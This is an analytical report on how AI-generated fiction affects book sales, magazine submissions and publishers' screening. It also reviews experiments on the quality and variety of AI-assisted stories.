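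The 14 percent rise in average revenue for novels with light AI text between 2023 and 2025 is harder to explain. Readers can hardly tell a novel with a few AI paragraphs from one with none, so a glut of AI books should have hurt both about equally. One possibility is that successful authors began to use a little AI. When one of them does, the sales of her next novel no longer count toward the "no AI" group, so that group's average falls even if nobody earns any less.

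Some of the "light" novels may contain no AI text. A novel can have 200 or more passages to check, so if the detector wrongly flagged one human passage in 2,500, about 8 percent of entirely human novels would end up in the light group. Combining the two groups avoids both problems. Their joint average fell by about 12 percent, a smaller but still large drop. Even this figure would be misleading if many successful authors moved straight to substantial use.

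A better test would compare the earnings of successive books by each author who never used AI. The study follows authors before and after their first AI book but does not make this comparison. It also has no sales data from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether revenue per novel was already falling.

### Fantasy, thrillers and Kindle Unlimited

If AI books caused the losses, human authors should have lost the most in the genres where AI spread furthest. The table gives average launch revenue for novels with no AI text, followed by the share of top-25 places that novels with substantial AI text held in the first and second quarters of 2026.

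| Genre | 2023 | 2025 | Change | AI share, first quarter | AI share, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | $14,128 | $19,098 | +35% | 5.8% | 21.8% |
| Sports romance | $33,618 | $27,081 | −19% | 12.6% | 17.5% |
| General romance | $24,400 | $22,407 | −8% | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | $20,699 | $19,826 | −4% | 15.7% | 39.4% |
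| Speculative and adventure romance | $18,694 | $11,970 | −36% | 20.3% | 14.2% |
| General and contemporary fiction | $35,349 | $22,052 | −38% | 21.8% | 17.5% |
| Crime and suspense romance | $35,514 | $22,989 | −35% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Mystery, thriller and crime | $20,079 | $12,638 | −37% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Human authors' revenue fell in seven of the eight genres, and revenue for all books together fell in six. The first-quarter figures fit the dilution theory well. Human authors lost at least 35 percent in genres where AI novels held more than a fifth of the top places, but lost under 20 percent or gained where AI novels held less than a sixth.

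The pattern disappears one quarter later, when the AI share jumps in fantasy and science fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that the second-quarter figures are noisy, partly because the sample has no releases after March, but a pattern that disappears this easily is weak evidence. The cause could also run the other way, since AI thrillers would move up the rankings if human-written thrillers lost readers for an unrelated reason.

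Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasize fantasy and horror, the genre that AI reached last and least, because a slump across the whole market should have hurt it too. Its revenue rose by 35 percent, which counts against a general slump but also shows how much a genre's revenue can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The 37 percent fall in thrillers could perhaps also be unrelated to AI, and eight genres are too few to rule that out.

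In the study, novels with no AI text also held 88 percent of the top places in the months and genres with the fewest AI releases, and 63 percent in those with the most. The lower share is almost automatic, because when a quarter of new books contain substantial AI text, some will appear in almost any list. The books on that list could still be selling more copies in total than before.

Kindle Unlimited seems to help AI novels. Novels with no AI text have a larger share of sales than novels with substantial AI text, but the gap is 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with the most books on the service than in those with the fewest. This is probably because subscribers can try an unknown author without paying extra. Amazon pays all authors on the service from one pool, so when subscribers read one author's book, the others earn less. The sales comparison covers only six genres, which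 differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues do not claim that Kindle Unlimited caused the difference.

### The top earners and "Coral Hart"

A few people have made a lot of money from AI novels. The most successful pen name in the study had eight such books, on which customers spent $1.7 million within a year of the first. The best-selling single novel brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies. Customers spent $25.5 million on AI novels by 466 pen names in the year after each name's first AI novel, and 15 of them accounted for more than a third of that total. The other 451 averaged about $37,000 each, before Amazon's cut. True earnings may be higher, because the study sampled titles and missed many of each author's books.

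The evidence that AI made authors more prolific is weaker than it looks. Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that of 385 pen names that kept publishing AI novels after their first, 287 raised their monthly output. But this group excludes names that stopped publishing them. Many names also first appeared in the data with an AI novel, so their earlier output was zero and any later book counted as an increase. The 374 names with earlier books in the sample published about 0.31 books a month both before and after their first AI novel.

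Some people publish faster than any unaided writer could. Krass describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books by ChatGPT on Amazon and aims for ten more each week, although some have not sold a copy. The best-known case is a South African romance author who goes by Coral Hart. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*, drawing on a New York Times report from February 2026, said that she produced more than 200 novels in 2025 and earned six figures. She published them under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. Sales that low can still add up to a large income because a book can take about 45 minutes to produce, by her account in The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market*.

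The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), an AFP interview published in October, describes Hart's process in more detail. Hart had spent 14 years in publishing and written several dozen books without AI. She says that a chatbot told simply to write a book will produce "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". She still chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines herself. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for story structure and Grok for sex scenes, then has AI check the draft for dropped plot threads and changes in characters' eye colour. Finally, a human proofreader removes telltale signs of AI.

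By October Hart had published 371 titles and said she had earned more than $1 million so far in 2026. She estimated that she had sold over a million copies in all formats, or about 2,700 per title, more than ten times the earlier figure. Either her sales grew enormously in 2026 or the two totals count different things; the newer one does not specify a period. She has an interest in looking successful because she sells training in her method and is preparing to launch software for other AI authors.

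Hart mentions her use of AI only when a sales platform requires it. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a publisher that discloses to shoppers that its novels are AI-generated, told the Times, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." Sales of undisclosed AI novels therefore show that many readers will buy them, but not that those readers would have bought them knowing AI was used. Hart answers her critics by saying that people return rubbish books. Data on returns would test that well, but Chakrabarty and colleagues had none.

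### Why the two Amazon studies seem to disagree

Reimers and Waldfogel reached a more reassuring conclusion about established authors, whose total output has risen while their output of books without AI has held steady. In the May 2026 summary of their study, they wrote that AI "has not displaced authors active prior to LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots. The two studies measured different things:

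| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | All kinds of new e-books, including many that nobody reads | Self-published genre novels with at least some sales |
| Period | 2020 to 2025, with author careers from 2008 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| Main outcomes | Number of releases, ratings per book | Copies sold, revenue per book |
| AI book | Any AI text in a 1,000-word preview | More than 25 percent AI text in the whole book |

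The most important distinction is between output and income, because authors can publish more books while earning less from each. If each book earns 17 percent less, an author has to publish 21 percent more books to make the same money, so higher output might even be a response to falling revenue per book. Readership could also fall while output stays stable, and neither study shows that people are reading as many human-written books as before.

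Reimers and Waldfogel also found that extra releases had no detectable effect on the number of ratings at each rank among a category's 200 most-read books. Human authors could still have lost readers. Suppose AI novels took 40 of the 200 places, spread evenly from top to bottom. Each place would have as many readers as before, but a fifth of those readers would now be reading AI novels. Such displacement probably explains only a little of the difference, because few AI books had reached the top by 2025, at least in the broader data.

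The two studies' AI shares differ so much because their definitions differ. Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in 52.7 percent of new e-books in 2025, while 28.6 percent of that year's novels in the other study had substantial AI text. Another 18 percent had light AI text, for a total of 46.6 percent. When light use is included, AI text was almost as common in novels that sold as in new e-books in general.

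### Rare phrases and the copyright argument

Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked how much successful AI novels resemble existing books. They counted an expression as "rare" if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five other volumes on Google Books, and appeared nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture." Such expressions made up 45 percent of the words in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning novels with no AI text. The gap was smaller among the top 200 of each, at 41.6 percent against 37.2 percent.

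Krass took this as evidence that "the degree of copying is high", which goes too far. Bestselling novels with no AI text scored nearly as high, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the measure cannot show copying from any particular book. It also cannot show that a person wrote the earlier phrase, so some of the overlap might come from chatbots repeating published phrases that other chatbots wrote.

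Prize-winning and shortlisted literary novels scored much lower, at 19.1 percent. They may be more original, but they may also score lower because well-known novels are often quoted or copied online, and a phrase that appears anywhere on the web does not count as rare. The study excludes each novel from its own Google Books comparison but does not describe doing the same for the web snapshot.

The AI novels that earned more also had more of these phrases, while the human-written novels showed no clear relationship between earnings and the phrases. The difference between the two trends has only borderline statistical significance. It gives some support to the idea that successful AI novels gain from recombining other authors' distinctive wording, but does not establish it.

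This bears on whether AI companies may train their models on books without permission. US law allows some copying as "fair use", and courts consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. Normally the harm is that people get the copy instead of buying the book. The market dilution argument also counts harm from a mass of new works that compete with the original without reproducing it. The Copyright Office endorsed this argument in 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria thought it could decide such cases, but he ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer their study as the missing evidence. It shows AI novels competing with human ones on a large scale, but it does not identify which companies' models produced them or establish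 that there would have been fewer if those companies had trained only on books they had permission to use.

In July 2026 Chakrabarty and colleagues still described the effect on the market as the central unresolved question in these lawsuits. That month a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, but it concerned pirated copies of books and did not test the dilution argument. Plaintiffs in the continuing suits will probably need to show lost sales of their own books. Many of those books came from traditional publishers, and this study covers almost no such books.

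## Sorting the submissions: Clarkesworld, Hachette and Amazon's upload limits

Sales figures and ratings cover only published works. They don't measure the labour of editors or shops that may have read and rejected many others. Science fiction magazines ran into this problem early because several of them take stories from anyone and pay for what they accept.

### How Clarkesworld came to close

Neil Clarke started the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* in 2006 and still edits it. He normally accepts submissions year-round and pays 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story. Even before ChatGPT, some people tried to collect that money with stories they hadn't written. In 2021 Clarke received a garbled version of a 1956 story by Raymond F. Jones, apparently produced by a program that rewords text to disguise plagiarism. Such cases were easy for him to spot and rare enough to be only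 a nuisance.

Until October 2022, Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or AI-generated stories, according to Fast Company Middle East (2023). He banned 50 in December and almost 120 in January. In mid-February, Clarke reported in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that 38 percent of that month's submissions had ended in a ban. On February 20, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he stopped accepting them. According to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023), he told the *New York Times* that he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. He normally received about 1,100 submissions a month.

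Clarke asked other editors about the spam. It was much worse at magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions, because websites promoting easy money sent people to them. Unfortunately, unknown writers also have the most to gain from those magazines. Clarke expected some editors to respond by opening for only a few weeks a year, inviting authors they already knew, or even blocking whole regions. He worried that these restrictions would hurt new and international authors.

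### What a doubling costs

If a first reader spends an average of five minutes on each story before rejecting it or passing it on, a normal month's 1,100 submissions take about 92 hours, a little over half of a full-time job. If machine-written stories double the number of submissions, the reading takes 183 hours, but the magazine publishes the same stories as before and subscribers notice no difference.

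Each published story also takes hours of reading. *Diabolical Plots*, a magazine that opens for limited periods, received 1,797 stories in July 2025 and accepted 25, according to Steffen's *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)*. At five minutes per submission, that is six hours of first reading for every story accepted. If unusable work doubled the number of submissions, it would be twelve hours.

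Five minutes is too high an estimate for an obvious fake, though. Clarke said the early ones were simple to reject and ban. If each takes one minute, 1,100 of them add only about 18 hours of work. Plausible fakes take far longer because somebody has to read them properly, so the workload can grow even when the number of submissions doesn't.

An editor who has only 92 hours must shift some of the burden to writers. She could give each story half the time, which is hard on stories that start slowly. She could read half the pile at random, which halves every writer's chances. Or she could read only people she knows, which takes her the least time but is worst for newcomers. If the people she knows sent 200 of the 1,100 genuine stories, she would finish in 17 hours, and the other 900 writers would have no chance.

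Some editors do seem to have begun shifting toward sources they trusted. *AI and Book Publishing* (2026), a retrospective by the small press Wildhouse Publishing, describes this shift. It also reports that *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily closed its online submissions a few months after *Clarkesworld* did, and that other outlets then closed with no date for reopening. This is one press's impression, and a count of debut stories in these magazines before and after 2023 would be much better evidence.

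### Clarkesworld since 2023

Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 stories from 133 countries in 2025, or 1,233 a month, excluding the AI submissions that had led to bans.

He had explained the new system on his blog in May 2025. Software he wrote checks each story as it arrives and moves suspicious ones to a separate queue, which only he reads. He changes the software regularly and doesn't say what it looks for, to avoid helping the spammers. He bans a sender only when he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks next time. When he decides the software was wrong, he moves the story back to the main queue, and he has published some of these stories.

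The separate queue stops surges from burying the other submissions. *Clarkesworld* has now got through several surges worse than the one that made it stop accepting work. But the queue doesn't save labour overall. Clarke says it has added substantially to his own work, which he accepts in order to stay open to unknown writers.

Submissions rose by roughly 130 a month in 2025, and suspicious stories rose by the same amount, so the number of apparently human stories hardly changed. At five minutes each, the extra suspicious stories took about 11 hours a month. No suspicious story came close to the second round of reading. The number of stories that reached that round fell by 20, to 179, but Clarke attributes this to editors doing more of the early reading, since they are pickier than his first readers. He accepted slightly more stories than in 2024, so at this magazine, at least, the suspicious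 submissions have not pushed out good work.

Still, Clarke says that dealing with AI has "temporarily derailed" the short submission periods he used to hold, with very good results, for stories in languages other than English. The writers who lost that opportunity are the kind of newcomers he was worried about in 2023.

He also sees no sign that the filter's mistakes have affected which stories he accepts, but he can correct only the mistakes he recognises. If he wrongly suspects a human writer and never changes his mind, he rejects the story, and it looks the same in his records as a correct rejection.

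The first waves of spam were fully generated stories from outside the United States, but Clarke now sees more partly generated ones, and the United States is the largest source. Blocking foreign submissions in 2023 would have shut out many honest writers and would not have stopped most of today's spam. Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that nobody knows how long the magazine's screening will keep working.

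### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the world, published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for April 2026 under its Orbit imprint. In March it cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one, which had sold almost 2,000 copies, according to Glynn's *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*.

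Readers had suspected AI for months. In a long video about the prose, a YouTuber called frankie's shelf listed unusually frequent words, such as "edge" (84 times) and "sharp" (159 times), which often made little sense in context. In January, Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, ran the novel through his company's detector, according to an article carried by Latest News. Dunne's *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations* gives the published figure as 78 percent AI-generated. Hachette acted only after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use, Publishers Weekly reported in *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026).

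Ballard denied writing the book with AI. She told the *Times* that her writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used AI without her knowledge. She also said she was pursuing legal action.

The word counts are weak evidence, since plenty of human novelists overuse a favourite word. The detector's result is much stronger evidence because Pangram has rarely flagged human writing in its tests, although Spero has an interest in showing that his product works. But a detector examines only the text, so it can't show whether Ballard or her friend used the chatbot, and Ballard's reputation depends on which of them did.

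On either account, Hachette sold a book that somebody had used AI to make, and it either didn't notice or didn't ask. Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, found it hard to believe that nobody there knew about the online discussion, because publishers buy self-published books largely based on online chatter. If he is right, Hachette had a warning from readers and ignored it until a newspaper called. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, thought Hachette was responding to the market more than to an ethical principle.

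Noorda also asked how authors who haven't used AI will prove it once accusations become common. Readers' suspicions are particularly unreliable, since reviewers have accused even authors whose books came out before ChatGPT of using AI. A good detector makes fewer mistakes. At the error rate of 0.04 percent cited for Pangram's 2026 version, a publisher that screened 10,000 human-written manuscripts would wrongly flag only about four. But each of those four authors could lose a contract, and they would have no way to defend themselves if the publisher treated the result as proof.

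Drafts are one possible way to show that a person wrote a book. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that in November 2026 the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped *Wild Horse Country*, denied using AI and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. Holloway's *Rakuten Kobo Took a 'Book Community First' Approach to AI* describes how the organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize collected notes, drafts and timestamped evidence from authors instead of relying on detectors. This is fairer than judging by a detector score alone, but it still makes innocent writers prove their work is their own, and it favours those who happen to keep their drafts. A cheat could also ask a chatbot for rough drafts.

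### What Amazon asks of authors

Amazon gets well over a million new e-books a year, too many to read the way Clarke reads submissions. In September 2023 it lowered its limit on new titles to three a day per KDP user. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing and expected the change to affect very few people, who could ask for an exception, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*. Its announcement did not give the new limit, but the company confirmed it to the Authors Guild.

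Amazon replaced this with a limit of ten titles a week in 2025. Since September 21, 2026, the limit has been two new titles per format per week, according to an Amazon notice quoted in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). An author can therefore publish two books a week, each as an e-book, a paperback and a hardback. Amazon's general help page mentions a limit and possible exceptions but gives no number.

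Amazon's 2023 limit of three titles a day was far too high to stop the growth. It allowed each account 1,095 titles a year, so fewer than 1,500 accounts could have published all of the roughly 1.6 million new e-books with detected AI text in 2025. Even Coral Hart, the prolific romance author, averaged only about four a week. Releases kept rising after the limit took effect, slowly in 2024 and then very fast in 2025.

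The limit of two a week is much tighter. Publishing the same number of books would take nearly 16,000 accounts, and anyone working at Hart's pace from a single account would have to cut output by about half. Bill Johns, who aimed to add ten books a week, the old limit, would have to cut his by four-fifths. Whether total releases fall depends on how many AI books come from people like these rather than from thousands of people who publish one or two each. The monthly counts of new e-books stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot show the effect yet.

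Since September 2023, Amazon has also required authors to disclose when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* count anything an AI tool created as AI-generated, even if the author then edited it heavily. If the author wrote the text and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, the text counts as AI-assisted, and the author doesn't have to disclose it.

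Oddly, this distinction means that a novelist must report a book if she rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's draft, but not if a chatbot polishes every sentence of her own. If Ballard's friend used AI only to improve what Ballard had written, *Shy Girl* might not have needed reporting either.

Entangled Text, which sells writing software, compared the current page with 94 archived copies and found that the rule has not changed since it began (*95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023*, 2026). Amazon doesn't show shoppers the information it collects, so the rule can't help them choose. It may help Amazon, which could compare refunds and complaints for declared AI books with those for other books. But authors have little reason to declare AI use honestly, and the AI share of new e-books more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 while the rule was in force.

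### Whom each remedy stops

Other companies have tried different measures. The most important distinction among them is who ends up paying.

| Remedy | Whom it stops | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Upload caps | People who publish in bulk from one account | Authors and small presses with long backlists |
| Account fees | Bulk publishers whose books earn almost nothing | Newcomers and hobbyists with few sales |
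| Disclosure to the shop | Nobody directly | Honest authors who use AI |
| Detection and screening | Senders of work that looks machine-made or very poor | Editors, and human authors whom they wrongly reject |
| Human-authorship labels | Nobody directly | Human authors, who have to apply |

Bulk publishers can get around a cap by opening more accounts. A blogger writing as renegadefolkhero describes spammers who upload fifty books a month through fifty accounts, one book each. Amazon has added identity checks, according to The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026), and these should make this harder. Barnes & Noble Press limits the total number of titles an account can have on sale, rather than how quickly it adds them. Since May 2026 the limit has been 100, and the company may remove any excess, according to its *Title Limit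 for B&N Press Accounts*. The limit also affects a small press that built up its list over twenty years, although the company will discuss exceptions.

Fees are meant to make extra accounts expensive. Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books to many shops, began charging $20 for new accounts in April 2026 (Austin, 2026, *Understanding D2D's Activation and Maintenance Fees*). It also charges $12 a year to any account that earned less than $100 in the previous twelve months. In an email to authors, Draft2Digital blamed "automated content farms" that risked harming the reputation of all independent authors.

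It is hard to design a fee that deters bulk publishers without burdening honest authors who earn little. Someone who opens fifty accounts and publishes a book a month on each would pay at most $1,600 for the first year. That is $2.67 for each of 600 books, so a couple of sales per book would cover it. An honest author who earns $50 a year loses $12 of it, or 24 percent. Lam, an author who earns less than $100 a year through the service, called the maintenance fee unfair. Clarke refused to charge for submissions in 2023, saying that it would sacrifice too many legitimate authors. A fee works best against people whose books sell almost nothing, and they include many beginners.

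Kobo, an e-book company that competes with Amazon, rejected 45 percent of the titles submitted to its self-publishing service in 2025. Its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, attributed more than 80 percent of those rejections to very poor books that looked AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026). By his figures, such books made up at least 36 percent of all submissions. This is the clearest case of a remedy reducing volume, because the rejected books never reached Kobo's shop, although their publishers could still offer them to Amazon.

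It is less certain whether Kobo's selection improved. Tamblyn found that detection software often flagged human writing and missed AI writing, so Kobo relies mainly on quality. That is sensible for readers, who don't want a terrible book whoever wrote it. But Kobo has not said how many genuine books it turned away. Indie Author Magazine's *Booksellers Combatting AI Spam Are Keeping Authors in Mind* reports that Tamblyn argued against a total ban on AI, which he thought would exclude "many books that deserve to be read".

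Holloway explains in *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content* that Kobo considered putting readers first but decided to put the "book community" first, which means refusing some AI books that readers might want to support authors. This policy brings back a gatekeeper, though a much more lenient one than a publisher, and Kobo will probably make some of the mistakes that Waldfogel described.

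Disclosure and labels are meant to inform people rather than keep books out. But authors have an incentive to keep quiet, because admitting to AI use can get them punished, while silence usually doesn't. Hart advised authors in the *Guardian* not to tell anyone. That same month, the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Cancellations like this make the consequences of being caught worse, but they also give authors another reason to fear admitting anything.

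A label for human work reverses the incentive, because it gives the people it identifies a reason to come forward. In 2025 the Authors Guild launched a "Human Authored" mark, which authors can put on a book after declaring that they wrote it themselves. It allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. If readers recognise such a label and care about it, it could be most valuable to newcomers, who have no reputation to reassure suspicious readers. But it relies on the author's word, so a dishonest author can get it just as easily. An honest declaration may also be wrong. If Ballard's account is true, she could have signed one for *Shy Girl* in good faith.

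## Experiments with AI-assisted stories

Sales and ratings data can't cleanly separate AI's effect on a book from differences in who chooses to use it. Even when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, that author had chosen which ones to write with a chatbot. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning writers to use the tool or not.

### No idea, one idea or up to five

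Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the first well-known test with fiction, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no help. The second could ask GPT-4, then a leading model, for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

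When writers could request up to five ideas from AI, readers rated their stories about 8 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for "usefulness". Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and whether it could become a published book. A single idea helped less. The writers did not seem to notice the improvement, since those with AI rated their own stories about the same as unaided writers did.

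Less creative writers gained the most. Before the writing began, Doshi and Hauser asked participants to list ten words as different from each other as possible, and scored how far apart the meanings were. AI ideas made little difference to high scorers' stories. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by about 11 percent, and readers found the stories up to 23 percent more enjoyable and up to 27 percent better written. That brought them level with the high scorers. Listing unrelated words tests imagination more than skill at prose, so this is not quite a comparison of weak and strong writers.

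The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, and 0.87 is 10.7 percent of that range. Some later papers report this as a 10.7 percent rise in similarity, which would be a far larger effect.

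### How better stories can make a duller collection

Suppose five people each write a story set at sea, and readers score each story out of ten. A chatbot then offers all five writers the same plot about a treasure map, which would score a 5. Only the three writers with weaker ideas accept.

| Writer | Without AI | With AI on offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shipwreck: 3 | Treasure map: 5 |
| B | Mutiny: 4 | Treasure map: 5 |
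| C | Stowaway: 4 | Treasure map: 5 |
| D | Ghost ship: 5 | Ghost ship: 5 |
| E | Talking whale: 6 | Talking whale: 6 |

The average mark rises from 4.4 to 5.2, and no writer does worse. Someone who reads one story at random is better off, but someone who reads all five gets the treasure map plot three times. If a repeated plot is worth half its mark to her, the collection's value falls from 22 to 21.

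Each writer who accepted the plot made a sensible choice, because repetition is a problem only for people who read the other stories too. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Their raters each saw only six stories, so a plot could seem novel to them even if the chatbot had given it to dozens of other writers.

If readers are tired of treasure maps, all three stories about them fail. The market has also lost the stories about a shipwreck, a mutiny and a stowaway, one of which might have been a surprise hit.

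### Where the variety goes

The chatbot in the original experiment gave similar ideas partly because it received the same instructions every time. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) invented ten authors, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and asked the AI for plots that each would write. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 91 for plots from the original instructions, though part of this difference may come from using a newer model for the personas. People who received the varied plots wrote stories as diverse as those of people who had no AI.

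AI help therefore doesn't have to make stories alike if someone arranges for each writer to get different suggestions. Nobody does this for authors who publish on Amazon, although they do write their own prompts.

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether that is enough, using the newer GPT-5 mini. They had 200 people write a story of 250 to 350 words and 400 people write a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had a chatbot, which they had to consult at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. The AI users' final texts were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings.

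The loss of variety would have been much greater if people had submitted the chatbot's first drafts, many of which opened with some version of "I woke up in". Most participants revised the drafts heavily. The final assisted stories were about as varied in wording as the unaided ones, but still more alike in style and narrative structure.

Jo and Raghavan also promised some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among the AI users who wrote sales pitches, the originality bonus increased variety on six of seven measures. Stories also varied more with the originality bonus, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants offered the originality bonus kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. Book sales may not provide the same incentive, especially in genres whose readers want familiar plots.

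Who comes up with the idea seems to matter most. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of sharing the work:

| Way of working | Similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | 0.65 |
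| Student plans, AI drafts and edits | 0.71 |
| Student and AI share every stage | 0.74 |
| AI does everything, student approves or rejects | 0.78 |

The study came out in November 2026 but used ChatGPT 3.5, so it is weak evidence of how well current models write. The pattern also appears in a relay experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, a somewhat newer model. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or a separate copy of the AI at each stage. Readers gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35, but the AI stories scored 0.19 for diversity, against 0.53 for the human ones.

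Two all-AI relays with no contact between them produced the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. People given the same starting prompt wrote one story about an AI joyfully waking up and another about scientists afraid that it would. They also discarded or transformed more of what they received, while the AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. However, the human relays set a low standard for quality, because the writers were paid strangers who each had at most 20 minutes.

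Essays show a similar loss of variety. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), a review of this research, one set of studies found that human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did.

### Do weaker creators still gain the most?

The finding that AI helps weaker writers more has also been replicated, but less convincingly. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, students who wrote poor stories on the first day improved the most on the second. Some would probably have improved anyway, because a person who has just written an unusually bad story tends to do better next time. No group wrote both stories without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from this effect.

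The word-listing test avoids that problem. On the first day, when students wrote alone, those who scored higher on the test wrote better stories. On the second day, when they used AI, their scores no longer predicted story quality. Stronger students did best when they controlled the early creative work. When AI did everything, the stories were rated less interesting on average than those the same students had written alone (4.72 versus 4.96 out of 7).

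Chen and colleagues' experiment with illustrators included a comparison group that worked without AI both times. In that group, artists who made a better first picture tended to make a better second one, with a correlation of 0.43. Among artists who used AI for the second picture, the correlation was only 0.13, which could be due to chance. The weakest quarter of artists gained the most from AI, but the differences between quarters were not statistically significant.

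These results fit the original finding that AI narrows gaps between people, but they come from older tools. The experiment with GPT-5 mini studied variety and incentives, not which writers improve. A better model might narrow the gaps further by doing more of the work itself, or it might reward people who know what to ask for.

### Why the illustrators stopped early

Artists with access to AI spent an average of 24 minutes less on a picture, which Chen and colleagues describe as "worse motivation". But their data suggest that the artists' attitude to work hardly changed. With or without AI, an artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when the picture had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes. AI users stopped earlier because they reached the stage of small improvements sooner.

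Without AI, artists who worked longer produced slightly better pictures, but with AI the extra time made no measurable difference. Stopping early was often reasonable, even if it meant some artists never looked for a better idea. The experiment did not test artists who have to compete against AI. They might give up, or they might work harder to make something a machine can't.

### Trained writers against trained models

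A different kind of experiment tests whether AI can match skilled writers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models had to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They all received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per passage.

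The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, leaving out the passages that the writers were imitating. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage; the first column of figures is calculated from the study's odds ratios.

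| Readers and question | AI with instructions and samples | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is better written? | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers: which is better written? | about 57% | 70% |
| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | about 51% | 80% |

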